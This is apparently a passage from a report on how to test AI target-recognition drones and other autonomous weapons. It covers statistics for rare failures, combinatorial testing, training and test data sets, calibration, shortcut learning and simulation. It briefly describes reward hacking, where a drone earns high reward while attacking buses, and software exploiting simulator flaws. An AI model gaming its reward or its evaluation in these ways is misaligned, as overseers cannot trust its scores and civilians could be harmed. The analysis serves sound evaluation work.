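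A strict test also rejects good weapons. A drone with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 flights without a failure. Allowing one failure in 473 flights raises its chance of passing to 32%. The manufacturer of such a drone would have good reason to ask for a longer trial, while the manufacturer of a worse one might prefer a short trial because the drone would be more likely to pass by luck.

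### Twelve environments and a million combinations

With 300 clean flights, testers can exclude an overall failure rate of 1%. But if they made 25 of those flights in each of 12 environments, the 1% figure holds for a war in which all 12 are equally common. If a commander wants to use the drone in only one of them, say desert with morning fog, only 25 of the flights are relevant, and a failure rate of up to 11.3% remains possible there. A drone that fails in one foggy attack in 10 would have a 7% chance of completing all 25 foggy flights without a failure.

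Even the 11.3% bound applies only to a single environment chosen in advance. To be 95% confident that all 12 bounds hold together, testers have to use a stricter confidence level for each one, which raises the bound to nearly 20%. Ruling out a 1% failure rate in each environment separately takes 299 clean flights per environment, or 3,588 in total.

Dividing the world into twelve environments is also coarse. If testers use ten factors, such as weather, light, terrain and camera angle, and distinguish four levels of each, they get 4^10, or 1,048,576, conditions. Trying each condition once would take 287 years at ten flights a day, and would prove little about any particular condition, since one flight without a failure excludes only failure rates above 95% at 95% confidence.

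### Designed experiments and tests of every pair

A designed experiment varies several factors at once according to a plan, so that each flight contributes to several comparisons. With three factors of two levels each (fog or clear air, dusk or daylight, jamming or none), there are eight conditions. If the testers fly each once, they can use the same eight flights to compare four in fog with four in clear air, four at dusk with four in daylight, and four with jamming with four without. If they instead started from clear daylight without jamming and changed one factor at a time, they would need 16 flights for the same comparisons. They would also miss a problem that fog causes only at dusk, because no flight would combine the two.

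Testers can save more by flying only a chosen half of the eight conditions, but then they cannot tell some explanations apart. In the usual half-plan, an apparent effect of jamming might really be a joint effect of fog and dusk. The testers have to either assume that the joint effect is small or fly the other half.

Trials work best when testers can measure something on every flight. Testers learn almost nothing about a rare failure from eight flights without a wrong attack. But if they measure how far away the drone recognises tanks, a few flights may be enough to notice that the distance drops from 3 km in clear daylight to 800 metres in fog at dusk, before anything goes wrong.

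Combinatorial testing is instead meant to trigger as many faults as possible in few runs, by including every pair of levels, or every set of three or more, somewhere in the schedule. Ten factors form 45 pairs, and two factors with four levels each can combine in 16 ways, so the schedule has to include 720 pairings. One flight includes 45 of them, so covering every pair takes at least 16 flights. Ten factors need somewhat more than that, because a schedule in which no pairing occurs twice exists for at most five four-level factors. Covering every set of three takes at least 64 flights, and every set of six at least 4,096.

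The Department of Defense's 2024 manual for operational testers lists combinatorial testing among the recent advances on which they should base their plans. Testers can also apply the idea to trials planned without it. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, by Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, describes how to calculate the share of all pairs, triples and larger sets of conditions that an existing collection of tests covers. The Army could do this for the manufacturer's past flights and might find, for instance, that nobody had flown the drone at dusk with jamming.

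### Why a few factors may be enough, and for which software

The case for relying on sixteen conditions out of a million comes from studies of how software fails. Researchers at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, examined 15 years of medical device recalls. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012), a set of slides for a talk at NASA, gives the example of a failure that occurred when the altitude was set to 0 metres and the flow was set below 2.2 litres per minute. The failure required both settings, so testing every pair of settings would have found it.

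*Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) reports the same pattern in several fields, where combinations of relatively few conditions caused the failures. NIST's fault data also cover a browser, a server, a NASA database and an aircraft collision-avoidance system, although researchers had planted the errors in the last of these. NIST (2016) calls the pattern the "interaction rule": one or two parameters cause most failures, and three or more cause progressively fewer. According to NIST's *Our Research Program*, all or nearly all failures in thousands of failure reports involved no more than six variables.

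Testing only pairs may still miss many faults. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* reports investigators' estimates that pairwise tests could identify anywhere from 50 to 97% of faults. Covering sets of six would be much safer, but 4,096 flights is more than most test programmes could afford on a range.

Kuhn and colleagues argue that if no fault needs more than n factors to trigger it, testing every combination of n factors is effectively exhaustive. They limit this claim to variables with a small set of discrete values, and exclude software whose behaviour depends on complex sequences of events. The drone's recognition software seems to fail both conditions. Its inputs are the brightness values of hundreds of thousands of pixels, and two photographs that testers give the same labels, such as "fog" and "dusk", can differ in every pixel. The drone's behaviour may also depend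 on a sequence of events, for example if it tracks a tank, loses it behind a building and picks up a bus on the other side.

A programmer's mistake about altitude and flow is in a particular line of code, and the device fails whenever both settings meet the condition, so one test that meets it is enough to expose the mistake. A neural network, however, calculates its answer from all the pixels together. It may mistake a tractor for a tank in one foggy picture out of 20, and a test schedule that includes only one picture of a tractor in fog would probably miss the error. The Department of Defense warns in its manual that AI models often depend heavily on operating conditions in ways that are hard to anticipate.

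Learned software may also fail mostly through a few factors, if the surroundings are described at the right level of detail. The NIST studies from the early 2000s cannot settle this, because they examined conventional programs. Combinatorial testing remains an efficient way to look for faults in the drone's hand-written code, such as the part that should call off an attack at the edge of the search area. For the recognition software, it is a sensible way to choose varied conditions, but testers cannot conclude that no faults remain just because the software passes every scheduled test.

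### The classic limits

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power faced the problem of rare failures long before anyone tested neural networks. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight computer whose chance of failing on a ten-hour flight must not exceed one in a billion. At that limit, one copy would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce a failure, and a single failure is too little evidence for a good estimate.

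Developers normally repair each fault they find, so perhaps they could measure the improvement and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli of NASA tried this with data from an experimental program. Over six stages of debugging, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1%. If the trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aviation target, and the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear at ten inputs a second.

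Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found similar diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. This is probably because faults that cause frequent failures appear first, leaving developers with the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

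Using two recognition programs instead of one does not reduce the number of trials needed to prove a very low error rate. If each program errs once in 1,000 pictures, and the drone attacks only when both agree, a wrong attack would happen once in a million pictures, provided the errors are independent. But programs written separately tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. In an experiment cited by Butler and Finelli, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident errors than independence would predict. Two networks trained on the same photographs of tanks could well share more errors than two programs from separate teams. To show by testing that joint errors occur less than once in a million pictures, the testers would need about 3 million pictures without a joint error.

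Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure formula to driving. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of continuous driving at 25 miles an hour. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, and showing that it is 20% lower than the human rate would take more than 11 billion, or about five centuries for the same fleet.

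Measuring the rate of a more common event takes far fewer miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that 3.9 million miles without an injury, about two months of driving for the fleet, would show that the injury rate is no worse than that of human drivers. Weapons testers could do the same by counting the times the drone locked on to a bus and then let it go, which should happen more often than attacks on buses. They would still have to know how often a lock on a bus leads to an attack.

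A weapon may not need to be as reliable as a flight computer. Littlewood and Strigini observe that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because simple, conservative designs that are less likely to fail also offer less protection against an enemy. If officials accepted a rate of one wrong attack in 1,000, they would need 2,995 trials without a wrong attack to show with 95% confidence that a weapon met it. That would be expensive, but perhaps feasible for a cheap drone.

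However, the rate per attack may be the wrong measure for a drone that searches on its own, because it can make an error on every object it examines. Butler and Finelli convert a failure rate per input, p, into one for a whole mission with the formula 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt), where K is the number of inputs per unit of time and t is the length of the mission. A drone that examines ten pictures a second examines 36,000 in an hour. If it misclassified one picture in a million and attacked on the strength of one picture, it would have a 3.5% chance of a wrong attack in each hour of searching. To reduce that to 0.1%, it would need an error rate of about one picture in 36 million. These figures are rough, since successive pictures are nearly identical and a sensible designer would require several to agree, but they show how a tiny error rate per picture can add up to a worrying risk over a mission.

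Specialists disagree about whether software reliability can be measured. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues that engineers can quantify it in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He thinks a developer who merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk that a measurement would have revealed.

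Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, object to readers who take their 1993 arguments to set a fixed numerical limit. They say the limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone can pay for. Cheaper computers have moved it by letting developers run far more simulated tests, but the test equipment and the software that decides whether each answer was right may themselves be wrong. They also found that some requirements had become harder to meet. The protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor was to fail no more than once in a billion demands, compared with once in 10 million for an earlier plant.

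### Using what testers already know

Strigini also defends Kalra and Paddock's conclusion in a message quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), a post to a mailing list for safety engineers. He writes that the conclusion is right if the miles a vehicle has driven without an accident are the only evidence of its safety. But testers normally have other evidence, such as design reviews, component tests and the records of earlier models, which they can take into account using Bayesian statistics.

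In a Bayesian analysis, testers first state how likely they consider each possible failure rate, and then revise these probabilities as results arrive. A simple version expresses the earlier evidence as a number of imaginary clean trials, m. After n real trials without a failure, the probability that the failure rate is below r is:

P(p < r) = 1 − (1 − r)^(m + n + 1)

If the testers start by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely (m = 0), they need 298 clean flights to be 95% sure that the rate is below 1%, almost the same as in the classical calculation. If they judge that their earlier evidence is worth 200 clean flights, they need only 98 more, which could save a great deal of money and time when the weapon is expensive.

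Needing fewer flights is justified only if the earlier evidence is really worth 200 clean flights. It may be worth much less if it came from a different desert or from a version of the drone with a different camera, and the 98 real flights by themselves exclude only rates above 3.0%. Two honest officials can also draw very different conclusions from the same results if they start with different values of m, and the flights cannot show which value was the better choice. After 60 clean flights, an official who started with m = 0 would put the chance that the rate is below 1% at 46%, while one who started with m = 200 would put it at 93%.

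The effect is much stronger when the requirement is far beyond what anyone can test. Littlewood and Strigini show that, for an observer with a particular form of prior ignorance, a program that has run for some period without failure has an even chance of running for the same period again. This observer would have to see a million hours without failure to give the program an even chance of running for another million. If the program has run for only 1,000 hours without failure, an observer can conclude that it has an even chance of lasting a million only by starting with almost the same belief. In the cases Littlewood and Strigini work through, the prior probability has to be at least about 46%, so the test contributes hardly anything.

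A manufacturer's good record is only limited evidence that its next product will be safe. If all n of its earlier products met their requirement, and we start out knowing nothing about its methods, the probability that the next one will do so is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successful drones, the sixth therefore still has a one in seven chance of falling short. This calculation assumes that the sixth drone is similar to the others, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no convincing way to measure similarity for software.

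They nonetheless prefer the Bayesian method because it gives a single probability for the event of interest, such as a failure in the next 100 hours, whereas the classical method gives only a bound on a parameter. The drawback, in their view, is that users have to put their prior beliefs into numbers, which is hard to do well. But an official who trusts a drone after 60 flights is already relying on something besides the flights, and stating the prior lets a sceptic ask what justifies the 200 imaginary flights it adds.

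### Assumptions that real trials break

The formulas above assume that the trials are independent. Suppose the testers make their 300 flights on 30 days, ten a day, with the same mock-ups in the same places. The light, dust and sun angle will be similar for all the flights on a given day. If flights on the same day always had the same result, the testers would have only 30 independent results, and the bound would rise from 1% to 9.5%. If flights on the same day were only slightly alike, with a correlation of 0.1, a standard correction would make the 300 flights equivalent to 158 independent ones, with a bound of 1.9%. The testers cannot estimate the correlation from their results if every flight succeeded, so they have to judge it from how they ran the trials, or reduce it by moving the mock-ups and spreading the flights over more days.

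Littlewood and Strigini also require test cases to be statistically representative of what the software will encounter in service. This conflicts with combinatorial testing, which gives rare combinations as much attention as common ones. If a drone fails in 2 of 16 such flights, its failure rate in service is probably not 12.5%, so the testers have to weight each result by how often the condition will occur. Enemy countermeasures may have no stable frequency to use as a weight, because an enemy who discovers that heated decoys work will use more of them. The condition the drone handles worst may then become the most common.

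Scorers also have to recognise each failure. If they notice only 80% of the wrong attacks, 299 apparently clean flights rule out rates above 1.25%, rather than above 1%. They might miss a failure if the drone aimed briefly at a truck before hitting the intended tank, or if nobody had written down which of two tanks the commander wanted attacked.

Finally, the calculation applies to one unchanged system, but engineers who see a failure will want to repair it. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it can make the software. They see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the software for a long time without a failure caused by that repair. Suppose the drone attacks a bus on flight 290, and the engineers retrain its software and then fly it nine more times without a failure. The drone has now made 299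 flights, but only the last nine tested the new version, and they rule out only failure rates above 28%. The testers could count some of the earlier flights as prior evidence, but they would first have to show that the retraining changed little apart from the drone's response to buses.

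## Tests of recognition software on recorded data

When engineers retrain the desert drone's software, its earlier flights lose most of their value as evidence, but the engineers can still test the new version on every picture in their archive. A computer that processes 100 pictures a second gets through 3 million in a little over eight hours. Because both versions are tested on the same pictures, the engineers can see which ones the new version gets wrong that the old one got right.

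An archive can be less informative than its size suggests. If the company took all 3 million pictures on 40 flights over two test ranges, its testers will learn a lot about how the software performs there but very little about how it would perform over a village in a river valley.

### Four sets of pictures

A developer trains recognition software by showing it labelled pictures and adjusting its internal numbers when its answers differ from the labels. Software with enough of these numbers can come close to memorising the pictures, so a high score on them is weak evidence that it can recognise new ones. The Department of Defense therefore forbids using training data to evaluate operational performance. Its 2024 manual for operational testers divides recorded data into four sets.

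| Set | Purpose | Contents | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | To teach the software | Real data, synthetic data or both | The developer, who gives testers access |
| Validation | To check learning and adjust settings | Drawn from the same population as the training set | The developer, who gives testers access |
| Test | To measure what the trained software can and cannot do | May come from the same population again | Developer and testers share it |
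| Independent test | To estimate performance in operation | Nothing from the other three sets; both familiar and unfamiliar examples | Government testers, who withhold it from the developer |

For recognition software, "validation" is only a step in training, a narrower meaning than it has for a whole weapon. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes a common method. The developer divides the pictures into, say, five parts, trains on four and checks the result on the fifth, then repeats this until each part has served as the check. Developers typically set aside a separate 10 to 30% of their data for testing.

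The developer knows the test set, so scores on it are too high even if nobody cheats. Suppose the developer trains 20 versions of its software, each of which would be right 90% of the time in the long run, and keeps the one that scores best on 1,000 test pictures. That version will score nearly 92% by luck alone. If only 100 of the pictures show dusk, the best score among the 20 versions on those pictures will be about 95%. On pictures not used to choose it, the chosen version would score about 90%.

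The operational test agency chooses the pictures for the independent set together with a "trusted agent", whom the programme manager appoints in consultation with the testers. The manual does not require this agent to be independent of the programme. If the testers report a new score after every software update, the developer can keep the changes that raised it and drop the others, and will gradually fit its software to the withheld pictures without ever seeing them. The department wants the independent set to grow over time, mainly to cover more conditions, but new pictures also help with this problem.

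The rule that the independent set must have no instance in common with the others does not exclude near-duplicates. Two video frames taken a tenth of a second apart are different instances, but they show the same tank in the same light. If one is in the training set and the other in the independent set, the software is being tested on something it has practically seen before. Testers can avoid this by withholding whole flights from training, or better still whole locations.

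Testers also need pictures unlike any in the training set, because the drone will encounter such scenes in use. The manual requires testing with unfamiliar examples and allowing for spurious or erroneous inputs. The department's guidebook, issued two months later by a different office, tells testers to verify that the training and test sets are "statistically similar". Similar pictures can show whether the software has learned more than the training pictures themselves, but they can't show how it copes with a new place.

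Testers should report accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar pictures separately, because whoever assembles the test set can change the overall score considerably by changing the mix. For example, software that is right on 98% of familiar pictures and 60% of unfamiliar ones scores 94% overall if a tenth of the pictures are unfamiliar, but 79% if half are.

### Accuracy, precision and recall

The manual requires test strategies to include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct. Precision is the share of the software's alarms that are real targets, and recall is the share of real targets that it finds:

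precision = true alarms / (true alarms + false alarms)

recall = true alarms / (true alarms + missed targets)

Suppose a drone's software finds 95% of targets and wrongly flags 1% of other objects. Testers try it on 20,000 pictures, half of which show targets. The Army then sends the drone to a desert where only one object in 200 is a target, and the software examines 20,000 objects there.

| | Test set | Desert |
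|---|---|---|
| Targets | 10,000 | 100 |
| Other objects | 10,000 | 19,900 |
| Targets found | 9,500 | 95 |
| Other objects wrongly flagged | 100 | 199 |
| Recall | 95% | 95% |
| Precision | 99% | 32% |
| Accuracy | 97% | 99% |

Two out of three of the software's alarms in the desert are false, although it is no worse at telling targets from other objects. It mistakes 1% of the other objects for targets, and there are now so many of them that these mistakes outnumber the targets. Its accuracy has still gone up, because most of its answers are now "not a target" and most of those are right. A program that never raised an alarm would be even more accurate, at 99.5%. The guidebook gives a similar example of a terrorism predictor that always predicts no attack and is right 99.99999% of the time.

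For 99% of its alarms in this desert to be correct, the software could wrongly flag at most about one in 21,000 other objects. Showing this with 95% confidence would require testing it on about 62,000 independent pictures of other objects with no false alarms. That many flights would be infeasible, but an archive might well contain enough pictures, provided they are varied.

A test set with many targets is still useful, because 100 targets would be too few to measure recall well. But the testers should recalculate the precision for the proportion of targets they expect in the field. They also have to consider what the other objects are, because software with a false-alarm rate of 1% on rocks and bushes may have a rate of 10% on farm machinery.

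Developers can usually trade recall for precision by changing the threshold at which the software raises an alarm. Some combine the two in a single number, such as the F1 score, which is their harmonic mean. The Department of Defense warns that this treats both as equally important, which is seldom true of a real mission. The drone's F1 score in the desert is 0.48. Another drone that found 48 of the 100 targets and flagged 52 other objects would have the same score, even though the first drone endangered 199 objects that were not targets.

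Averages over several kinds of object have a similar weakness. Suppose the software correctly labels 99% of 9,900 trucks but only 40 of 100 ambulances. Its recall is 98.4% if the testers pool all the vehicles and 69.5% if they average the figures for the two kinds. Neither number shows how often the software mistook an ambulance for a tank, which is what a commander most needs to know about the ambulances.

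### Distribution shift and the Air Force experiment

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a system and the data it receives in use. In the desert example, only the mix of objects changed. The pictures themselves can also change, for instance with a new camera, season or angle of view.

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described an experimental target-recognition program that performed well in perfect conditions. The experimenters first gave it data from a sensor that viewed one surface-to-surface missile at a slant. They then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, and the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", Simpson said. Defense One reported his account in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, which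 Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Radar Sweep* (2021) passed on that December.

The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the result does not show which change caused the problem. Simpson blamed the training data. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, told Defense One that software becomes brittle when its training pictures come mostly from one vantage point. An air force cannot photograph a rival's missiles from every side as easily as a carmaker can photograph more pedestrians.

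The 25% was a rough figure for one experimental program, and it cannot serve as an estimate for a detector built in 2026, but the underlying difficulty remains. In *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, a 2025 presentation from the Institute for Defense Analyses, Jordan and Sparrow warn that small and sometimes undetectable changes in the input can alter the output of AI software. They consider comprehensive testing "no longer feasible" for many AI components.

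### Confidence that does not match the results

Simpson was more worried that the program estimated its accuracy at 90% when it was right only a quarter of the time.

Recognition software often attaches a confidence score to its answers. The scores are well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are correct. A designer might rely on these scores and let the drone attack only when its confidence is above 85%. If the software were as overconfident as Simpson's, three in four of the attacks allowed by this rule could be mistakes. The rule would also fail when it was most needed, in unfamiliar conditions, because the software would give no sign that anything was unusual.

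To check calibration, testers group the software's answers by stated confidence and compare that confidence with each group's actual success rate. They have to do this separately for each condition, because an average over the whole test set can hide a large gap in one of them. If 5% of the pictures show fog, and the software is 65 percentage points too confident in fog but perfectly calibrated everywhere else, the average gap is only about 3 points.

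The software's reported confidence can be wrong even when no picture looks unusual. In the balanced test set above, 99% of alarms were correct, so an average confidence of 99% would have been right. In the desert, only 32% of alarms are correct because targets are rarer, so software that still reported 99% would be badly overconfident. Engineers can correct for this if they know how rare targets are, but a commander may not know that on the first day of a war.

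### Shortcut learning

Software can also get the right answers for the wrong reason, which is called shortcut learning. Suppose the company photographed its tanks on a sandy range, where they left fresh tracks, and its trucks on a paved road. The software may learn to recognise the tracks in the sand, because they predict the label as well as the tank does. If all four data sets came from the same range and the same road, the shortcut would work in all of them, and software that attacks tractors in a ploughed field would still score well on the independent test.

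The Department of Defense says in its guidebook that neither developers nor operators usually know in advance which relationships in the data will be most useful for prediction. It also mentions "giraffing", in which software detects giraffes where there are none because its training pictures contained too many of them. A drone trained mostly on pictures with tanks in them could similarly detect tanks that aren't there.

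Testers can look for shortcuts by altering pictures. They might erase the tank and leave its tracks to see whether the software still raises an alarm, or move the tank on to tarmac, which should not change the result. They can also produce a saliency map, which marks the parts of a picture that most influenced the result. If the marked areas lie on the sand behind the tank, something is wrong. These methods cost less than test flights, but altering pictures reveals only the shortcuts that somebody thought to test for, and a person still has to interpret the saliency map.

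Synthetic pictures that show computer-generated tanks in hundreds of landscapes can remove some shortcuts, but they can also introduce new ones, for example if every generated tank has slightly sharper edges than a real one. The department advises testers to compare real and synthetic pictures statistically, for example with principal components analysis, which finds the directions in which a collection of data varies most. If the two kinds of picture vary in quite different ways, what the software learned from the synthetic ones may not carry over to real tanks.

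### How closely a test set resembles a war

Testers can try to measure whether their pictures are adequate, and the Department of Defense suggests two measures in its manual. The first is how much the test set differs from the training set, since a test made up of near-copies of the training pictures is too easy. The second is whether the test set includes the combinations of features that occur in the operating environment.

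The second measure resembles the combinatorial coverage that Kuhn and colleagues calculate for ordinary software. An archive that includes 684 of the 720 pairings of ten four-level factors covers 95%. But a pairing counts as covered even if the archive has only one picture of it, and the 36 missing pairings may be common. If one of them is fog with the camera pointing straight down, 95% coverage gives the Army little assurance that the software will work when it fights in a foggy valley.

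A change to the test set can also improve one measure without improving the other. Adding pictures of snow makes the test set less like the training set, and so more demanding, but it doesn't make it a better test for a drone that will only fly over sand. A tester needs both figures and has to know where the drone will fly.

This last requirement is the main weakness, because nobody has data from the next war. Testers can compare their archive only with past wars, exercises and written expectations. Under the manual, they are to build the independent set around existing scenarios, such as those the department uses for defence planning. If the planners expect open desert and the testers collect pictures of it, the archive will closely match the plan, but the plan may be wrong. An enemy may also change how its vehicles look to deceive the software.

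A country at war has better recorded data for these tests. Freedberg (2025) reports in *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* that Ukraine raised the success rate of its drone strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. People choose the targets and the AI controls only the final approach, so these figures measure hits and are little evidence of whether software can distinguish a tank from a tractor. Pictures from Ukraine also seem unlikely to help much against a different army on a Pacific island. But they would show vehicles with mud, nets and battle damage, which vehicles parked on a test range usually lack.

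### From a picture score to a weapon

Software can also score well because the test pictures are better than those the drone will take. Developers usually clean their data before training, which can mean correcting labels and removing corrupt items or outliers. If they also remove blurred pictures from the test set, the score no longer measures how well the software handles blur, which the drone's camera will still produce. Wrong labels also distort the score. If people labelled 1% of the pictures wrongly, perfect software would appear to be right only 99% of the time, and testers could not measure an error rate of one in 1,000 without first checking the labels.

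Recognition software is only one part of a weapon. The think tank CNAS (2025) notes that technical measures of a module may not correlate directly with operational performance. People can make a large difference, for example. In an article on the American exercise Scarlet Dragon, Air & Space Forces Magazine cites a test in which AI alone achieved 44% precision, human analysts about 85%, and analysts using AI cues on where to look more than 95%.

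If "precision" has its technical meaning here, more than half of the AI's own alarms were false. That could be acceptable in a tool for analysts, who discard the false alarms and have fewer places to search. In an autonomous weapon, no analyst would be there to discard them. A good record under supervision is therefore weak evidence that the software would perform well unsupervised, unless someone recorded the software's own errors separately from the team's.

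### Software that the manual leaves out

The four data sets suit supervised learning, in which every picture has a correct label. The manual still excluded reinforcement learning and generative AI in July 2026, when the Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, showed it with its original date of December 2024 and no changes. In June 2026, the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* listed no guidance on testing AI newer than the 2025 guidebook.

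Jordan and Sparrow announced a second edition of the guidebook that would add material on generative AI and more on reinforcement learning. As of March 2026, officials also planned to revise the department's policies on weapons testing by the end of the year, according to an update to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the congressional auditors at GAO. The update does not mention the manual by name, so it is uncertain whether the revisions will remove the exclusion.

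Systems trained by reinforcement learning are hard to test on recorded data. A drone that learned by trial and error to search a valley makes a series of choices, and each choice changes what its camera sees next. If it turns left where the recorded flight turned right, the archive has no images of what it would see. Individual turns are also hard to score because there is often no single correct choice, and the drone can only be judged on the result of the whole search.

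The department's guidebook treats the reward the software learned to maximise as the natural measure of its performance, on the grounds that any better measure would also make a better reward. But if the designers rewarded the drone for destroying tanks and forgot to penalise attacks on buses, it could earn a high total reward while attacking buses. Testers would have to count those attacks separately, which requires surroundings that respond to the drone's actions.

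## Tests in simulation

In a simulation, the surroundings respond to what the drone does. If the desert drone turns left, the computer calculates what its camera would now see, and the drone chooses its next action from that view. Testers can therefore judge whole missions and run far more of them than any test range could.

If a computer can simulate a ten-minute search in one minute, a thousand computers can simulate 1.44 million searches a day. They could test the million or so combinations of conditions in less than 18 hours, compared with 287 years for real flights. This speed is possible only if the drone's software can run faster than it does in flight. The Department of Defense warns that some decision software may run properly only in real time, in which case the simulations would take about a week.

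Simulation can also reproduce conditions that a range cannot provide safely or secretly. For example, it would be too dangerous to use live ammunition to test whether a drone attacks a full bus. *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a report from about the end of 2024 by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), says that no American range has enough equipment to imitate a powerful enemy's jammers. The Navy and the Air Force have looked to a shared simulator, the Joint Simulation Environment, for tests they cannot run on the ranges because the enemy forces would be too complex or numerous, or because the test would reveal secrets.

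### From a software model to a live aircraft

Testers usually start with everything simulated and replace the simulated parts with real ones.

| Step | What is real | What is simulated | Faults it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | The drone's software, or a simplified model of it | Processor, sensors, aircraft, surroundings, enemy | Bad decisions |
| Hardware in the loop | Software and the drone's own processor | Sensor signals, aircraft, surroundings, enemy | Late answers, or answers that differ from those on the developer's computer |
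| Virtual | An operator as well | Aircraft, surroundings, enemy | Misread displays, misunderstood orders |
| Live, virtual and constructive | A flying drone, perhaps with crewed aircraft | Some of the targets, weapons and forces | Faults in the airframe and the radio links |

At the first step, the Department of Defense recommends using the exact software that will fly, where practical, because a simplified model may not contain the fault the testers are looking for. The Army's contract therefore also needs to require the manufacturer to supply that software or a working imitation of it.

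The second step can reveal surprising faults. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes an AI pilot trained to fly simulated F-16 fighters. When the team moved it to a different type of graphics processor, its neural network gave slightly different outputs for the same inputs. The differences were only about 0.000001, but the software acted 50 times per simulated second and they accumulated, sometimes enough to turn a win into a loss. The team suspected that the processors rounded numbers differently, so they truncated the inputs to six decimal places and the outputs to two.

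In a virtual simulation, real people operate simulated equipment, whereas in a constructive one the people are simulated too. A constructive simulation can run at many times normal speed because it doesn't have to keep pace with a human operator, as a virtual one does.

Live, virtual and constructive testing combines simulation with real equipment. In July 2026 an uncrewed jet, the YFQ-44A, fired a real AIM-120 missile at a target that existed only as data, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. Such a shot can show whether the missile leaves the aircraft safely and whether the aircraft passes it the right information, but not how the missile's radar would perform against a real aircraft, because the radar has no physical target to detect.

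Ranges can also fly real aircraft and simulate only the shots. DOT&E describes the Open-Air Battle Shaping system, which calculates in real time whether a simulated missile would have hit a live aircraft and removes the "killed" aircraft from the exercise. Its recordings are useful afterwards for checking the simulators.

### Checking the simulator

Someone has to test the simulator as well. Verification might catch a wrong sign in its equation for air resistance, while validation might show that the equation itself is too crude for the intended use. Accreditation is an official decision to accept the simulator's results for that use. (The American rules for all three are in a separate instruction, DoDI 5000.61.)

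The decision has to name a specific use because a simulator can be good for one purpose and useless for another. A flight simulator's landscape may be realistic enough for a student pilot to practise landings, but recognition software might distinguish the simulated trees from tanks far more easily than it could distinguish real trees from tanks.

Testers validate a simulator mainly by flying some of the simulated missions for real and comparing the results. The Department of Defense advises testers to compare the spread of the results as well as the average. Suppose the drone recognises tanks at an average distance of 3 km in both the simulator and the desert, with a standard deviation of 100 metres in the simulator and 500 metres in the desert. If the distances follow a normal distribution and the drone needs at least 2 km to break off a mistaken attack, it would almost never recognise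 a tank too late in the simulator, but it would do so in about 2% of approaches in the desert.

Even a perfect match between simulated and real flights holds only for the conditions compared. If all the real flights took place in clear air, the comparison could not have exposed an error in the part of the program that draws fog, because that part did nothing in the matching simulated runs. Testers have more reason to trust the simulator in conditions between those they have flown. If it matches real desert flights at 15 °C and at 35 °C, it will probably match at 25 °C too, unless something changes abruptly in between.

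Good live data are also scarce. DOT&E complains that the quality of position recordings varies from range to range and even between aircraft in the same trial, which makes it hard to reconstruct what happened. The ranges lack instruments to record all the radio signals in a test, and without those recordings engineers often cannot validate digital models of jammers and radars.

Models of the enemy are weaker still. Adversaries were developing new threats faster than the department could build detailed models of them, and some recent shipboard electronic warfare programmes had only two threat models that the intelligence agencies had validated. Some of these shortfalls may have been fixed since, but a model of a foreign missile always depends on what spies and analysts have learned about it.

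Testing software in the same simulator it learned in is close to testing image-recognition software on its training pictures. The software may have learned to exploit an inaccuracy in the simulator, such as an aircraft that turns slightly too tightly, which would raise its scores only in that simulator. The Department of Defense recommends government-owned simulators that are independent of the developer. This helps most if the developer has never trained its software in them.

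### Searching for failures automatically

Even with a fast simulator, testers have to choose which conditions to run. The simplest method is to draw them at random, so that each run has a different wind, sun angle, camera fault and arrangement of vehicles. Developers do the same in training, where they call it domain randomization, to keep the software from relying on one set of conditions.

Random runs find rare failures slowly. If the drone attacks a tractor only in a combination of fog, low sun and camera angle that occurs once in 100,000 runs, a million runs will contain about ten examples. The testers will have used nearly all their computing time on missions that went well.

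An automated search uses each result to choose the next run. Suppose the drone passes when visibility is 3 km and fails when it is zero. The search program tries 1.5 km, then 750 metres or 2.25 km depending on the result, and so on. After ten runs it has located the boundary between passing and failing to within about 3 metres. Testers learn much more from runs near this boundary than from runs at 3 km, where the drone nearly always succeeds.

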